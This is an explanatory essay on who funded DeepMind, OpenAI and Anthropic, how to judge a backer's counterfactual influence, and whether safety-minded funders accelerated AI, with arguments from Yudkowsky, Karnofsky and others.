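# The Early Funders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Whether They Changed the Course of AI

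## Who paid for the first AGI labs, and what it means to ask whether they mattered

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Three organisations set out to build it between 2010 and 2021: DeepMind in London, then OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. None of these AGI labs had a product to sell at the start, so each depended on a small number of rich people to pay for research. Several of these people paid because they feared the technology and hoped that a lab with careful backers would be safer than one without. A safety-motivated funder is a backer whose stated reason for paying was to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Some of these funders belonged to, or were close to, effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most useful ways of doing good.

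People who follow the industry disagree about what effect this money had. Some think the labs would not exist without it, while others think someone else would soon have funded them. They also disagree about whether the backers who feared AGI sped up its development.

### The backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010. Their first major investor was Peter Thiel, whose venture capital firm, Founders Fund, put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that this bought half the company. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn invested later. Tallinn was an Estonian programmer who had made his fortune from Skype, and his fund ended up with about 1%. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The share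 counts at the sale come from the British company register, as reported in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*.

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. Its launch post named nine donors, including Musk and Thiel, who had together "committed" $1 billion (OpenAI, 2015), but far less arrived. Musk testified in his suit against the company that he gave $38 million in total, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The other large backer with a safety motive was Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $30 million grant in 2017 (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It is now called Coefficient Giving, and most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

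Former OpenAI staff led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A (the first in a series of share sales to investors), which Tallinn led and Moskovitz joined. A $580 million Series B followed on 29 April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried led the round. He was head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that FTX bought its own stake for $500 million in 2021, some months before the Series B was announced.

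The funders' motives are harder to establish than the sums. Tallinn explained his in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). A *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, posted on the forum LessWrong, reports Thiel's motives second-hand. For Bankman-Fried, the only evidence is his general outlook, which Kahn (2022) described in an article on the damage that FTX's collapse did to effective altruism.

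| Lab | Year | Backer | Sum | What the backer got | Stated motive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Peter Thiel (Founders Fund) | about $2.25 million in the first round | about half the shares, down to 27% by the sale; a board seat | reportedly, in part, the appeal of a contrarian bet | Metz and colleagues; Pulse; *Book review* |
| DeepMind | after 2010 | Jaan Tallinn | not public | a small stake; a board seat | to "displace money that doesn't care" | Semafor |
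| DeepMind | about 2012 | Elon Musk | not public | shares, 3% at the sale | to be closer to the making of the technology | Metz and colleagues; Pulse |
| OpenAI | from 2015 | Elon Musk | $38 million, by his testimony | post of co-chair; no shares | safety, and a future that companies like Google would not control alone | Bloomberg; OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | a board seat for its director, Holden Karnofsky | a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance | Open Philanthropy |
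| Anthropic | 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | not public; he led a round of $124 million | shares; he took no board seat | as at DeepMind, with misgivings about adding another competitor | Anthropic; Semafor |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dustin Moskovitz | not public | shares | none in the announcement | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 2021–22 | Sam Bankman-Fried (FTX) | $500 million | about 8% of the company | none on record for this purchase; a prominent effective altruist | Blockworks; Kahn |

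On this evidence, Thiel does not count as a safety-motivated funder of DeepMind, though critics of the billionaires who feared AI sometimes group him with them. The size of an investment is also a poor guide to how much it mattered. FTX paid more than 200 times what Thiel's firm first paid for its stake in DeepMind, but got a far smaller share of Anthropic, which already had about 40 staff and $124 million in funding.

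### What a backer's influence is

A backer's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if that backer had stayed out. Nobody can observe the second history, so any account of it rests on argument. The answer also depends on which difference is meant. A backer might have affected whether the lab existed at all, when it started or reached a given point, how large it became, or its character, meaning who controlled it, what it worked on and how much it prioritized safety.

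A backer is decisive if, without them, the lab would not have existed, or would have started much later or been much smaller or different. A backer can matter a great deal in one of these ways and not at all in the others. Musk was making a claim about OpenAI's existence when he told the jury, "Without me, it would not exist." Open Philanthropy made no such claim for its grant, writing that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue and that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It was betting that it could influence the lab's character.

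What usually stands between a backer and that description is replacement: other money taking the place of a backer who stays out, in full or in part, at once or later, on the same or worse terms. The basic reckoning is that a backer's effect equals the effect of the money on the lab, multiplied by the share of the money that nobody would have replaced:

$$E = M \times (1 - r)$$

Here *M* is the money's effect on the lab, and *r* is the share of the money that others would have supplied. The backer changed nothing if *r* is 1 and is responsible for the whole effect if *r* is 0.

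The formula is so simple that it can mislead, as an invented example shows. A lab with no other funds receives $10 million and spends $5 million a year, so its runway (the time before its cash runs out) is two years. Suppose that without this backer, other investors would have provided $8 million six months later. Then *r* is 0.8, and the backer's share of the effect under the formula is a fifth, or $2 million.

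That answer is right only once both labs have run out of money. During the first six months nobody has replaced any of the backer's money, so *r* is zero and the lab without the backer does no work. By month six it is $2.5 million of research behind, and it stays that far behind until month 24, when the backed lab runs out of money. The other lab continues for about five more weeks and stops after spending $8 million instead of $10 million. It has done a little over 19 months of work, compared with the backed lab's 24, and all of it came half a year late. So "80% replaced" leaves both a delay and a shortfall, and someone who cares about when the research happens may mind the delay more than the missing fifth.

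Even this overstates how easily other investors could have replaced the early funders, because it assumes the founders could wait. People without salaries take other jobs. If the team would have broken up in month four, investors arriving in month six would find no lab to fund, so the early money would have determined whether the lab existed as well as when it was funded. A lab with a year's reserves, however, would barely notice a six-month gap. The terms of the replacement money matter as well as the amount. Investors who demand a product by next summer may leave the lab just as large but change what it does. A modest shortfall can also rule out a whole experiment. If the experiment worth doing costs $9 million, a lab whose budget falls from $10 million to $8 million can't run it.

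The effects of individual backers don't have to add up to their combined effect. Suppose a lab needs $10 million to open, two people give $5 million each, and nobody else is interested. If the lab would fail without either one's money, each of them is decisive. But if either would have covered the other's half, neither is decisive, even though the lab would not exist if both had declined. Many disputes over who "made" a company are of this kind, and both sides are right about the facts.

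Accelerating AI means bringing forward the date at which it reaches a given capability anywhere, not just at one lab. Opening a lab six months sooner may move that date by less, because its researchers might have done similar work elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, for example, left Google to become OpenAI's first research director. Investors who would have funded the lab if another backer hadn't also still have their $8 million, and may spend it on a rival. But the effect on the field can also exceed the effect on the lab. Metz and colleagues trace OpenAI's founding partly to Musk's anger at losing DeepMind to Google. If that is right, the money invested in DeepMind in 2010 helped bring about a second lab five years later.

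### What the evidence can bear

No document records the share *r*, because nobody reports the investments they would have made but didn't. The surviving evidence is of what people paid, promised, wrote and later remembered, and each kind is unreliable in a different way.

Filings are the most solid evidence. American non-profits report their income to the tax authorities, and according to TechStory those reports show $133.2 million in total donations to OpenAI's non-profit through 2021, with nothing from YC Research, one of the nine donors named in the launch post. This roughly matches OpenAI (2024), which reported less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. But these filings can leave out donors' names, and some rich people give through funds that pool many donors' money, so a gift can be on record without outsiders knowing who made it. Company registers name the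 shareholders, but only on one date. DeepMind's return from the time of the sale lists Founders Fund at 27%, but doesn't show that it had once held about half.

Funding announcements are reliable for dates but not for amounts. When OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding in 2015, it said it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Lists of backers can also be incomplete. Anthropic's list for its Series A ends with "and others", and AI Directory cites a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind's Hassabis was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's page on its grant to OpenAI is unusually valuable because it dates from the time of the decision and explains the reasons much more fully than these other sources. However, OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication, and grant-makers do not usually share their worst doubts about a new partner with that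 partner.

Emails and notes from the time are useful because their writers did not know how things would turn out, but the public record is selective. Most of the correspondence on OpenAI's early years became public because one side in a lawsuit chose to publish it. In its 2024 post, OpenAI quoted Musk's 2015 promise: "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." Taken literally, this makes every other early donor replaceable, since Musk would have filled any gap. But the same post says that he withheld funding two years later. Omitted words can also change a quotation's meaning. Musk's side quoted him as insisting, on a call in September 2017, that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI later responded with fuller notes, in which he asks how to "transition from non-profit" to something that would be both essentially philanthropic and a corporation. OpenAI selected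 those notes too, so a reader who wants the full context has to go to the exhibits.

Testimony under oath and cross-examination can correct a funder's claims about how much he gave. Musk wrote in March 2023 that he had given OpenAI $100 million. In a television interview not long after, he put it at "some number on the order of $50 million", The Tribune reported. On the witness stand in April 2026, he said it was $38 million "in strict monetary terms", a figure that DW had already attributed to an economist consulted by his own legal team. Cross-examination is much less able to test his claim that "Without me, it would not exist", because nobody could witness what would have happened without him. Musk also had a financial reason to make that claim, since he was seeking damages based on his contribution. The jury did not settle the question, because it found in May 2026 that he had sued too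 late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

People recalling events outside court are under no such discipline. Mallaby says of Thiel's investment that "there was no plan B". But Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future* reports that Hassabis also told Mallaby he could not have got DeepMind off the ground without David Gammon, a much less famous investor. Both statements can be true, as with the two $5 million donors. Still, both rely on the memory of a founder whose company succeeded, and founders like to tell stories in which their company nearly failed.

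Two cases in which a backer withdrew come closest to measuring *r* directly. Founders Fund went back on a promise to put $10 million into DeepMind's third round, and Hassabis found a substitute so late that the company nearly missed payroll. According to OpenAI, Reid Hoffman covered its salaries and operations when Musk withheld his money in 2017. Both labs found replacement funding, but they already had staff and a reputation to help attract it, which a lab seeking its first funding does not.

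## Decisive or replaceable: the two cases

Two of the backers have given opposite accounts of how much they mattered. Musk told a jury in April 2026 that OpenAI would not exist without him. Tallinn wrote in September 2025 that his critics wrongly assume AI would have come much more slowly without his investments. Each account suits the man who gave it. Tallinn was answering people who ask why someone worried about AI invests in it.

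Both claims could be true, because Musk was talking about one lab and Tallinn about the speed of the whole field. But the views behind them conflict. Losing one backer could end a lab if very few people would pay for AGI research, whereas it would hardly matter if good founders could always find someone else.

### The case that the backers were decisive

The first evidence for this case is that few people wanted to fund AGI research in 2010. In a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled pitching DeepMind to British venture capitalists, of whom "there weren't very many". The business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. "People were quite confused," he said. In an interview transcribed on Versolexis, he said almost nobody was working in AI at the time and "everyone thought AI was a dead end".

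The refusals were reasonable. An angel investor (someone who puts their own money into young companies) who writes the blog Tremendous says he would have turned DeepMind down too, even though he was writing in 2026 and knew how well it had done. His objections are that it had no product, no revenue, no path to revenue and an inexperienced founder. The last is a little unfair, since Hassabis had already run companies.

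In a market this thin, late funding can do as much damage as no funding, as Hassabis's account of DeepMind's first big project shows. His team wanted a program to learn the Atari game Pong from only the pixels on the screen. The program failed to win a single point for what felt like six months, though he says it may have been two. DeepMind had raised only a couple of million dollars, and the money was running out even though he and his colleagues took no salary. He began to wonder whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning whole games.

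If the money had run out a few months earlier, DeepMind would have had nothing to show the next investor except a program that lost at Pong. Its team might well have broken up before anyone else offered funding. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he would have found some way to work on AI "in academia or wherever", but a professor with a few students couldn't have hired dozens of researchers as a company could. His persistence is therefore only weak evidence against the argument that the early money was decisive.

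The early money may also have brought in later money by paying for work whose results persuaded other investors. On this view, those who invested a few million dollars in DeepMind in 2010 deserve some of the credit for everything it raised afterwards.

Musk's case for himself is different, because much of it isn't about money. Bloomberg reported that he made his claim while OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, was pressing him on why he had given $38 million after promising up to $1 billion. Musk answered that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that Musk valued his money, reputation and ideas together at more than $100 million. In testimony quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), he said, "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people". He also said he had provided "all of the initial funding".

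Musk also gave a reason why nobody else would have done it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and "there was no counterbalance". Anyone who wanted to create one had to be very rich, able to lure researchers away from Google and worried enough about Google to give the money away. Musk traced his worry to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Few people met all of these conditions, and if that quarrel was the reason for the founding, another billionaire would not have had the same motive.

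This shows that OpenAI would not exist without Musk only if his co-founders could not have found another famous backer and his money was most of what OpenAI had when it needed it. The claim that he provided "all of the initial funding" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that other donors gave more than $90 million, unless "initial" means only the first months.

Musk's own testimony also suggests a weaker claim that is easier to defend, that without him OpenAI might have existed but not as a non-profit. He recalled early discussions about funding OpenAI by means other than donations, and said he could have started it as a for-profit company but chose not to. So the founders could at least imagine an OpenAI that sold shares to investors. But investors would have wanted something in return, whereas Musk described his $38 million as "essentially free funding" in The Decoder's *Elon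 Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. That would still make him decisive for the lab's character, though not for its existence.

### The case that others would have paid

Tallinn's argument is mainly about the founders. He says that prominent people in AI have "no trouble raising funds". He thinks that if he had declined to invest in Anthropic, venture capital firms would most likely have funded it from the start, as they did several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff. He adds that Anthropic might even have got a better price for its shares.

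Tallinn guesses that Anthropic took his money because its founders did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to have much influence on their early strategy. If he is right, other investors would have supplied the same money, but on different terms. His claim to have been replaceable covers only how fast Anthropic grew, so he could still have affected what kind of company it was.

Another argument is that large companies already wanted the same researchers. Musk testified that Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay at Google. Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did, according to the *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. If researchers have standing offers from some of the richest companies in the world, a new lab may mostly change where they work.

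This argument works well for the pace of AI but poorly for whether a particular lab would exist. If Sutskever had stayed at Google, that would not have helped OpenAI. Musk argued that Google's hold on the talent was the reason a rival needed someone like him. The argument also assumes that the researchers would have done similar work at a similar speed inside a large company. That may be true of some of them, but a large company has products to look after, and its managers may not let a dozen of their best people spend years on games.

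People who think the early backers were replaceable can also point to how much money came later. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was more than 260 times what Musk had given. With that much money available, a lab that started a year or two late might have caught up by hiring more people and buying more computers, and it could have learned from what others had published in the meantime.

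OpenAI had seven years of work behind it when Microsoft invested $10 billion. Nobody was offering that much to a handful of founders in 2015. The size of a later investment shows what a successful lab can raise, not what the same people could have raised before the lab had done any work. The early backers were replaceable only if later investors would have been willing to come in early, or to fund a similar lab that had survived without the missing backer.

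### What happened to start-ups that just missed out

Economists have studied a similar question with ordinary start-ups. *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2011) compared companies that only just attracted enough interest from investors with companies that only just failed to. A simple comparison of funded and unfunded companies would not show the effect of the money, because investors try to choose the better companies.

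The researchers used the records of two groups of angel investors, Tech Coast Angels in southern California and CommonAngels in Boston. At Tech Coast, members said whether they were interested in a company before anyone committed money. Companies that interested 15 to 19 members had a 17% chance of getting funded, and those that interested 20 to 24 had a 38% chance. Getting a few more interested members can easily be luck, so the researchers compared companies on either side of 20. The two sets were alike in size, industry, stage of development and the amount they sought. They did something similar with members' scores at CommonAngels, which gave them 130 companies that had pitched between 2001 and 2006.

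Among these 130 companies, those that got angel money were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to survive for at least four years, and they ended up with more employees and patents. The researchers also compared companies only by which side of the threshold they were on, which removes more of the influence of the investors' judgement. Those above it still did better on all three measures.

The rejected companies could look for money elsewhere, so the gap in survival between them and the funded companies estimates what a backer changed, after allowing for other funders who could have stepped in. About two-thirds of the 130 companies survived, which by a rough calculation means about three-quarters of the funded ones and a little over half of the rest. So perhaps three in ten of the funded companies that survived would have failed without their angel backers.

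Rejected companies found it hard to replace the angels. The funded companies were 70 percentage points more likely to have received venture funding of any kind. That figure includes the angels' own investment, so it implies that only about three in ten of the rejected companies found such funding anywhere. This supports the thin-market view. However, Kerr and colleagues excluded the Tech Coast companies that withdrew before a decision, most of which did so because a venture capital firm had funded them. The results are therefore a better guide to a lab like DeepMind in 2010 than to one that investors were competing to fund.

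The study gives less support to the idea that a first backer makes the second possible. Companies just above the threshold were no more likely to raise money later than companies just below it. This result is tentative, because crossing the threshold raised a company's chance of angel funding by only about 32 percentage points, and a study of 130 companies could miss a modest effect.

*The Globalization of Angel Investments* (Lerner, Schoar and colleagues, 2016), a larger study, found the opposite when it applied the same method to 578 companies near the thresholds of 13 angel groups in 12 countries. Angel funding raised a company's chance of surviving the next year and a half to three years by 14 to 23 percentage points and made it more likely to raise money afterwards. The researchers suggest that American start-ups, unlike those elsewhere, have enough sources of money to reach large investors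 without an angel's help.

That explanation would fit the AGI labs, since DeepMind, in London, needed its first backer and Anthropic, in San Francisco, did not. But Lerner and colleagues also found that the benefits of angel funding did not depend on how much venture investment a country had. If plentiful money were the reason, the benefits should have been smaller in countries with more of it. The study covered only 13 groups, though, which may be too few to settle the question.

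Angels also give advice and introductions, and neither study can separate the effects of these from those of the money. Kerr and colleagues suggest that money may not be the main thing angels provide, which is closer to what Musk told the jury than to a count of dollars. The companies were also not much like AGI labs. In the international study, the average applicant wanted $1.2 million, close to the size of DeepMind's first round, but 40% of applicants already had revenue. Still, the studies give a reason not to start by assuming that a backer was either decisive or replaceable, since most backed companies that survived did not owe their survival to the backer, and most rejected companies did not find another.

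### Why the year matters

Replacement depends on how many other people would pay at that moment, so a lab can have an irreplaceable backer in one year and a replaceable one a few years later. Suppose that a lab loses its backer and turns to *n* other investors, each of whom has a chance *p* of agreeing, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them agrees is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

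If each investor has a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, a founder who knows two of them has a 19% chance of getting funded, and a founder who knows twenty has an 88% chance. In practice investors listen to each other, so a founder's chances in a thin market are worse than this calculation suggests. When they all think AI is a dead end, the twentieth will probably refuse for the same reason as the first. Their opinions also improve together, and if each investor's chance of agreeing rises to 50%, a founder who knows only five has a 97% chance.

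Thiel's changing view of DeepMind shows how fast this can happen. He was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because few others would, but by late 2012 he thought the company too expensive and too mainstream to put in more, according to the *Book review*. The review calls "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012, and it does seem odd for a company with no product. The high price is easier to take seriously, since it suggests that others were now willing to pay. The same investor could have been decisive in the first round and replaceable two years later. Even then, other investors' interest did not guarantee money on time, and DeepMind nearly missed payroll after Founders Fund dropped out of the third round.

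The competition for researchers changed too. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that he had expected to "have the field to ourselves for about four or five years", because American companies were overlooking the talent in Britain. If he was right, the argument that large firms would have employed the same people does not hold for DeepMind's first years, and nobody else was likely to make up for a year that DeepMind lost. The argument is much stronger for 2015, when Google was trying to keep Sutskever.

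The early backers may be part of the reason that later ones were replaceable. Hassabis says the success of DeepMind and a few other companies showed investors that ambitious technology companies could succeed outside Silicon Valley, and that American venture capitalists and technology companies have since invested there. Something similar may have happened with AGI labs. Investors deciding whether to fund Anthropic in 2021 could look at DeepMind and OpenAI, while investors in 2010 had no such examples. If so, Tallinn may be right that others would have funded Anthropic, and one reason would be that people like him had already funded DeepMind.

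### What would tell the two views apart

Three kinds of fact bear on which view is right for a given lab and year.

- Rival offers matter most if they came before the deal closed, with a name and a sum attached. David Gammon told DeepMind's founders in 2010 that he was ready to invest, provided that they first came to his home and pitched to his wife and three sons, as Blockworks recounts from Mallaby's book. How far that made Thiel replaceable depends on how much Gammon could have paid. The absence of other offers proves less than it seems to, because founders tend to stop looking once they have the money.

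- When a backer stopped paying, the lab either found a substitute or had to cut back. If it found one within weeks and kept its staff and projects, the backer was probably replaceable by then. If researchers left, or the lab dropped work it had planned, the backer mattered even if someone eventually covered the whole sum.

- The terms of the next deal show how much choice the founders had. Investors who pay a higher price for each share and ask for little control are probably competing with others. A founder who gives up half the company in the first round, as Hassabis reportedly did, probably had few alternatives.

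## Did funders who feared AI speed it up? The case against them and their defence

A backer who made a lab possible shares responsibility for any harm it does as well as any good. If OpenAI would not exist without Musk, as he told the jury, then he helped build the technology he says he was afraid of. Most of the funders' strongest critics on this point also fear AI. They think a few rich donors, and the worried researchers around them, helped start the race to build AGI.

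Some defenders of the funders reply that more careful labs were worth some loss of time. Others say that somebody was going to build AGI anyway, and a few think that speeding up AI early on made it safer.

### The charge

Critics within the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, donors and writers who want to prevent advanced AI from causing a disaster, argue roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to make a very capable AI safe, so every year before one arrives is valuable.
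2. Safety-motivated funders gave the AGI labs money, and their support persuaded worried researchers that these were good places to work.
3. The labs used the money and the researchers to build more capable systems, and published enough about their methods for others to follow.
4. Their success drew in larger companies that did not share the funders' fears.
5. The labs' safety research was not worth the lost time.
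6. So the funders made the danger worse.

The main evidence is the history of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that OpenAI built before ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was overseeing safety research at OpenAI when he helped lead this work. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, he argued after GPT-2 that the company should make its next model as large as possible, as fast as possible, but not release it straight away. The head start was supposed to give OpenAI time to make the model safe. He wanted to train it on 10,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips, when most researchers thought a few dozen were a lot. Some colleagues wanted to go more gradually, but they lost the argument.

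In January 2020 Amodei and several colleagues published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves with more data, more computing power and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Four of the group later helped found Anthropic. Any rival could learn from the paper that spending more on training was likely to produce a better model, so a lab trying to keep a lead had reason not to publish it.

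The language models also helped bring in Microsoft's money. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last holdout against Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion. OpenAI's game-playing program and robotic hand had not impressed him, but a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 won him over just enough for the deal to go ahead. Much of the money then paid for the Microsoft computers on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

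Most of OpenAI's rivals were slow to invest heavily in large language models, which is good evidence for the charge. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, yet its executives would not pool the company's computing power to train one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. After GPT-3, researchers at Meta asked for the resources to build large language models, but their managers weren't interested. Chinese companies were cautious too. DeepMind was a partial exception, because it put more resources into language models after GPT-3. But if most rivals needed to see ChatGPT before they would spend heavily, they probably wouldn't have built something like it as soon without OpenAI.

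The link from this history back to the funders is weaker. OpenAI's staff chose to build bigger language models, and Musk had already left by then. Safety researchers wanted these models, but so did Sutskever, who was keen to test his ideas about scaling, and Altman, who wanted to take the biggest risk he could. To blame the funders, critics have to show that OpenAI would have run short of money or people without them. Some argue that Open Philanthropy's grant kept OpenAI going after Musk left and made it respectable to sceptical safety researchers.

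An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has publicly rejected much of the charge, including the dismissal of the company's safety research, and does not consider Hao a reliable source on Anthropic. The value of that research is the hardest part of the dispute to settle. Some critics think nobody will ever be able to control AGI well enough, so they would give the research little credit whatever it found.

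### Yudkowsky's verdict on OpenAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the labs' harshest critics, but he also helped them get started. TIME (2023) describes him as a founder of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their creators want. In 2000 he started the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

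Altman's remark is weak evidence of why OpenAI was founded, because he may have enjoyed giving a famous opponent of AGI some of the credit. His claim is still plausible, since Yudkowsky spent years telling people that AGI was possible and would matter more than anything else, and some of those he convinced decided to build it.

On the podcast Bankless in February 2023, Yudkowsky recalled a conference on the risk of an AI disaster that Musk had attended. He said he had hoped that powerful people were finally taking notice. He called the result, OpenAI, "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything", according to the *Full Transcript*.

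Yudkowsky objected mainly to OpenAI's promise to share its technology widely. The founders worried about a small elite controlling AI, but he thinks it hardly matters who controls a powerful AI if nobody knows how to build one that won't kill everyone. If researchers did find a way to make one safe, he expects it would depend on strict limits on how much thinking the system does, which anyone with a copy could remove. An essay on the Future of Life Institute's site, written when OpenAI had just launched, made a similar point with a story about an atomic bomb that anyone can build cheaply. To stop any one country from gaining a monopoly, the elites send instructions to every household, and within a week people have blown up both hemispheres.

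OpenAI soon became less open. It held back the full GPT-2 for about nine months, and it sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the model. So it mostly did not do what Yudkowsky feared, which was to give its most powerful systems to everyone. This does not answer the complaint that OpenAI sped up the field, because selling a model can also attract imitators.

Yudkowsky also claimed to know Musk's motive. He said Musk chose a plan that sounded like openness and progress because friends had been calling him a Luddite for worrying about AI. This is a guess, and Musk gave a different reason under oath, saying he acted because of Google's dominance.

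### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI. He answered the charge on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT came out. His argument was roughly this:

1. Faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, which is bad if nothing else changes.
2. OpenAI has also done good things, including setting some important precedents.
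3. Without OpenAI, some other company would probably be doing similar work with less concern for the risks.
4. Much of the point of the grant was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions, so the grant could be good even if OpenAI was not.
5. So the fact that OpenAI sped up AI does not show that it, or the grant, did more harm than good.

This is a modest conclusion, and Karnofsky called the question "highly debatable". He also said that Open Philanthropy accepts some risk of harm. It studies the possible downsides of a large grant and generally goes ahead if it still expects more good than harm.

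Whether OpenAI did more good than harm depends largely on when the other company would have reached the same point. If it would have done so at the same time, the world lost no time to prepare and simply gained from OpenAI's greater concern for the risks. But if the other company would have taken five years longer, the world gave up five years of preparation for a somewhat more careful company.

Karnofsky did not name the other company, but the obvious candidate is Google, which already owned DeepMind. It isn't clear that OpenAI was more worried about AGI than DeepMind's founders were. Some defenders make an easier comparison, saying that AGI could have come from the finance industry or Facebook and that it is much better to have DeepMind and OpenAI in the lead. That may be a good reason to have funded DeepMind, but it is a weaker reason to have funded OpenAI, since DeepMind already existed.

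People who agree about the other company can still disagree about how much each lost year of preparation adds to the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if the other company builds AGI first and 15% if OpenAI builds it at the same date, and that each lost year adds two percentage points. If OpenAI brings AGI forward by two years, the risk is 19% and its founding was a good thing, but if it does so by three years, the risk is 21% and its founding was a mistake. Someone who thinks a lost year adds only half a point could accept nearly ten years of acceleration. Many of Anthropic's defenders think this way, and say that its critics would sacrifice far too much for a small delay.

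### Somebody will lead, so it should be careful people

A more general argument for funding a careful lab does not depend on what OpenAI did:

1. Some company will build AGI whether or not careful people take part.
2. A company with some of the most capable models can reduce the risks in ways that outsiders can't.
3. To stay in that position, a company needs a great deal of money and has to keep building more capable models.
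4. People who take the danger seriously will use the position better than people who don't.
5. So careful people should be among the leaders, and donors who fear AI should help them to get there.

Karnofsky argued much of this case in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, when he was already working at Anthropic. He thinks a leading company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. He also thinks it can attract staff by behaving responsibly, which pushes rivals to do the same, and can use its own models to find out how dangerous AI is and tell the public.

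Karnofsky rejected the common view that the AI companies would all like to slow down but are afraid of falling behind. He thinks many of the people running them don't believe in the risks, some may not care, and they would be pleased to have one less competitor if Anthropic gave up. If everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expected only "a slight slowing down", because others would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to advance more slowly, but he thinks this way of slowing it would do more harm than good. Other defenders of Anthropic say this is because it would mainly leave AI in the hands of people who don't worry about it.

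Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, its co-founder and president, so he is not a neutral judge. But the bigger problem with using his argument to defend the early funders is that he was talking about 2025, when several very rich companies were competing to build AGI and the loss of one might not have made much difference. The funders of OpenAI made their decisions between 2015 and 2017. If Hao is right that most large companies held back until they saw ChatGPT, then OpenAI's success helped create the competition that now makes dropping out seem pointless. Joining Anthropic in 2025 could therefore be reasonable even if funding OpenAI ten years earlier was a mistake.

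Anyone who thinks they are more careful than the current leader can also make this argument. According to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose account Windows Central reported, Musk, Altman and Sutskever started OpenAI because they feared that Hassabis might use AGI to become a dictator. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they distrusted Altman. Both groups may have been sincere, but the result was three labs competing to build AGI. A funder who accepts the argument therefore needs some way to tell whether a new lab will replace a careless leader or just add to the competition.

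The critics have trouble saying what the funders should have done with the money instead. Yudkowsky admitted on Bankless that even the organisations he respected had no good way to use very large sums. With a billion dollars, he said, he might try to pay researchers to leave AI development. He had no faith in a political solution either. His co-author Nate Soares seems to have more, and the interviewer in Persuasion's conversation with Mallaby recalled being struck by his optimism about what public policy could achieve. The lack of a good alternative does not excuse a harmful investment, since the funders could have kept their money. But it means that refusing to fund a lab might have achieved little beyond some delay.

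### Was it good to speed up early?

Some people at OpenAI believed that faster progress in its early years would make AI safer. Their concern was that chips keep improving even when AI research does not. If researchers then discovered how to make good use of those chips, AI might go from harmless to dangerous with little warning. They called the unused computing power a "hardware overhang". The argument runs:

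1. Safety researchers learn much more from real AI systems, even weak ones, than from theory alone.
2. Chips get better and cheaper whether or not anyone uses them for AI.
3. If AI research takes off late, developers will have much more computing power waiting for them, so they will get from weak systems to dangerous ones more quickly.
4. So an early start gives the world more time with systems that are good enough to study but too weak to do much harm.

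Altman took a similar view in an OpenAI post about its plans for AGI. He wrote that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because there would be less spare computing power. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote that the effect seemed real in hindsight. He guessed that it outweighed all the extra work the safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly in the preceding five years.

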